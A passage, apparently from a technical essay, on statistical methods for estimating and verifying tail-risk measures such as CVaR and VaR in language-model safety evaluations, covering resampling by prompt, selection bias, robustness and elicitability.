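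The bootstrap can account for this if it resamples prompts instead of outputs. The evaluator draws 100 prompts with replacement, keeps all ten responses to each, calculates the risk measure from the resulting 1,000 losses, and repeats the process many times. Averaging each prompt's ten losses before calculating the measure would be a mistake because it changes the risk being measured.

The bounds for small samples also need independent observations. For the CVaR bound with a fixed cut-off c, the evaluator can average max(x − c, 0) over the responses to each prompt and apply Gaffke's method to the 100 averages. For a Berk–Jones band, the simplest solution is to pick one response per prompt at random.

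Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by recording one loss per prompt and assuming that the prompts are independent draws from the population. Benchmark prompts may not be independent. If an author wrote 25 versions of each request, the evaluator should resample whole families of versions. With only a handful of families, no method, including the bootstrap, can give a precise estimate for untested families.

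### Choosing after seeing the results

Suppose a developer runs independent tests on ten versions of a model. Each version has a true CVaR of 0.40, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05. The lowest estimate will be about 0.32 on average, although the version that received it is no safer than the others. If each test gives a 95 per cent upper bound, the chance that this version's bound is below 0.40 is about 40 per cent.

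The developer can divide δ by ten, which increases the margin above the estimate from 0.08 to 0.13. Or the developer can choose the version using half of the outputs and calculate the bound from the other half, with a margin of about 0.12. The second method works even if nobody counted how many versions the developer tried, as long as the second half stayed unused. However, when the versions really differ, a choice based on half the data is more likely to be wrong.

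Choosing the level or the distortion function afterwards requires a similar correction, unless the bound comes from a confidence band that covers every level.

Even with a valid bound, a developer can choose a measure that makes its model look safer. Of the two chatbots compared earlier, the one that gave dangerous medical advice had the lower CVaR at levels below 0.6. Its developer could report CVaR at 0.5 with a valid bound and hide the reason for concern. The developer should therefore choose the measure, level, judge and rules for excluding outputs before the test, and label any later analysis as exploratory.

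### Sensitivity to a single score

If one of the worst outputs in a test of n outputs gets a score that is too high by d, the mean rises by d/n and CVaR at level β rises by d/(n(1 − β)), which is five times as much at level 0.8 and a hundred times as much at 0.99. In a test of 1,000 harmless outputs, a single false alarm with a loss of 1 raises the mean from zero to 0.001, the √u measure to 0.032 and CVaR at 0.99 to 0.10, but leaves VaR at 0.99 at zero.

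Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, showed the same contrast with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives. The 99 per cent VaR was 8.9 million and the expected shortfall at the same level was 9.3 million, but adding one very large loss changed expected shortfall far more than VaR. They then proved that every subadditive distortion risk measure defined by a weight curve has this sensitivity to extreme losses.

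They call an estimator robust if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate, for all sufficiently large samples. Their notion of a small change includes moving a tiny share of the losses any distance at all. The argument then has two steps:

1. If the weights reach all the way to the worst quantiles, moving a tiny share of losses far enough changes the measure by any amount. A robust estimator must therefore give no weight to some range of quantiles at the very top, and the same holds at the bottom.
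2. A subadditive measure has weights that never fall as the loss gets worse. If they were zero at the top, they would be zero everywhere.

No such measure can be both subadditive and robust in this sense. Even expected loss is not robust. Cont and colleagues suggest averaging VaR over a band that excludes the worst outcomes, which is robust but not subadditive. They note that if the band leaves out less than 1/n of the distribution, the estimate from n losses is indistinguishable from expected shortfall. The distinction between robust and non-robust measures is therefore of little use for a test of any particular size.

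For losses between 0 and 1, the conflict largely disappears. Moving a share ε of outputs anywhere on that scale changes CVaR by at most ε/(1 − β), which shrinks to zero with ε. One of Cont and colleagues' results implies that this continuity makes the CVaR estimate robust for such losses. VaR can be less robust, because its robustness requires a unique quantile, and when a judge uses only a few fixed scores, the quantile at level β may not be unique. But CVaR is still sensitive in practice. If 0.5 per cent of outputs are false alarms with a loss of 1, they can raise CVaR at 0.99 by 0.5.

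Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to this definition of robustness. If two distributions can count as close despite having completely different tails, a robust measure has to ignore the tail, which is what a risk measure is supposed to detect. They use a stricter idea of closeness that also compares the average of |x|^p, and define an index of robustness as 1 divided by the smallest p that makes the estimator robust. For subadditive measures the index can't exceed 1. CVaR and expected loss both reach 1, while the proportional hazard transform u^a has an index of a, so √u has an index of one half. By this index, replacing VaR with CVaR loses some robustness, but no more than replacing it with an ordinary average would.

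*Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) raises a different objection, that robust risk measures always produce pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals". Model evaluation carries a similar risk when a score uses only a band of quantiles, because outputs with losses above that band can get worse without changing the score.

Regulators have not settled on one risk measure either. According to Ruodu Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures*, the Basel IV rules for banks use both VaR and expected shortfall, the European Solvency II rules for insurers use VaR, and the Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall.

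An evaluator of a language model can read the extreme outputs, an option that a bank with a list of past losses often lacks. People can correct mistaken scores under the sampling plan described above, and there is no reason to trim an output whose score is right, because it belongs in the tail.

### Checking forecasts against outcomes

A developer may forecast the tail risk of a deployed model and later compare the forecast with what happened. To rank several forecasters, people usually give each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, then compare average penalties, where lower is better. A risk measure is elicitable if there is a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the measure's true value, whatever the distribution of losses. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean.

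No penalty does it for CVaR alone. Suppose model P has a loss of 0.5 on every output, and model Q has a loss of 1 on 10 per cent of outputs and zero on the rest. Both have a CVaR of 0.5 at level 0.8. If a suitable penalty existed, its expected value would be lowest at 0.5 for P and also for Q. Now send half of all requests to each model. The expected penalty for this mixture is the average of the other two, so it would also be lowest at 0.5. But the worst fifth of the mixture's outputs consists of 5 per cent with a loss of 1 and 15 per cent with a loss of 0.5, and its CVaR is

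(0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.625

The penalty would therefore reward the wrong forecast. Among concave distortion risk measures, only expected loss is elicitable by itself.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, provided that the quantile at level β is unique. To see why, let v be the forecast of VaR and define, for an outcome x,

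m = v + max(x − v, 0) / (1 − β)

As with the cut-off c in the earlier CVaR bound, the average of m is lowest when v is the true VaR, and it then equals CVaR. A penalty can therefore use m to test v and then compare the forecast of CVaR, called e, with the average of m. For losses between 0 and 1, one penalty from Fissler and Ziegel's family is

penalty = (2 − e) × m + e²/2

Since 2 − e is positive, the best v is the one that makes the average of m as low as possible. With that v, the average penalty is lowest when e equals CVaR. For the ten-loss sample at level 0.8, the averages are:

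| Forecast of VaR | Forecast of CVaR | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 (correct) | 1.219 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.531 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.500 |

(Any VaR forecast from 0.4 to 0.6 would do equally well here because of the gap in the sample, but the best CVaR forecast is still 0.75.)

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that this makes it possible to compare joint forecasts of VaR and CVaR, but not forecasts of CVaR alone. Anyone who publishes a CVaR forecast for a model should therefore also publish the VaR at the same level. Fissler and Ziegel extend the result to mixtures of finitely many CVaRs, provided the forecaster also supplies the quantile at each level. Their theorem doesn't cover the √u measure, which mixes CVaRs at infinitely many levels.

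*Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) takes the opposite approach and designs new measures to be elicitable. Expectiles, an older alternative, are elicitable and can be coherent, but the mean is the only expectile that is a distortion risk measure.

Evaluators can still estimate CVaR and check a safety claim even though there is no penalty for CVaR alone. They can calculate the fixed-cut-off bound on CVaR from new outputs, using the developer's VaR forecast as c, and compare it with the claimed limit. The outcomes still need accurate scores. If a jailbreak spreads through a deployment, a million outputs from the same week may provide little more evidence than a single observation.
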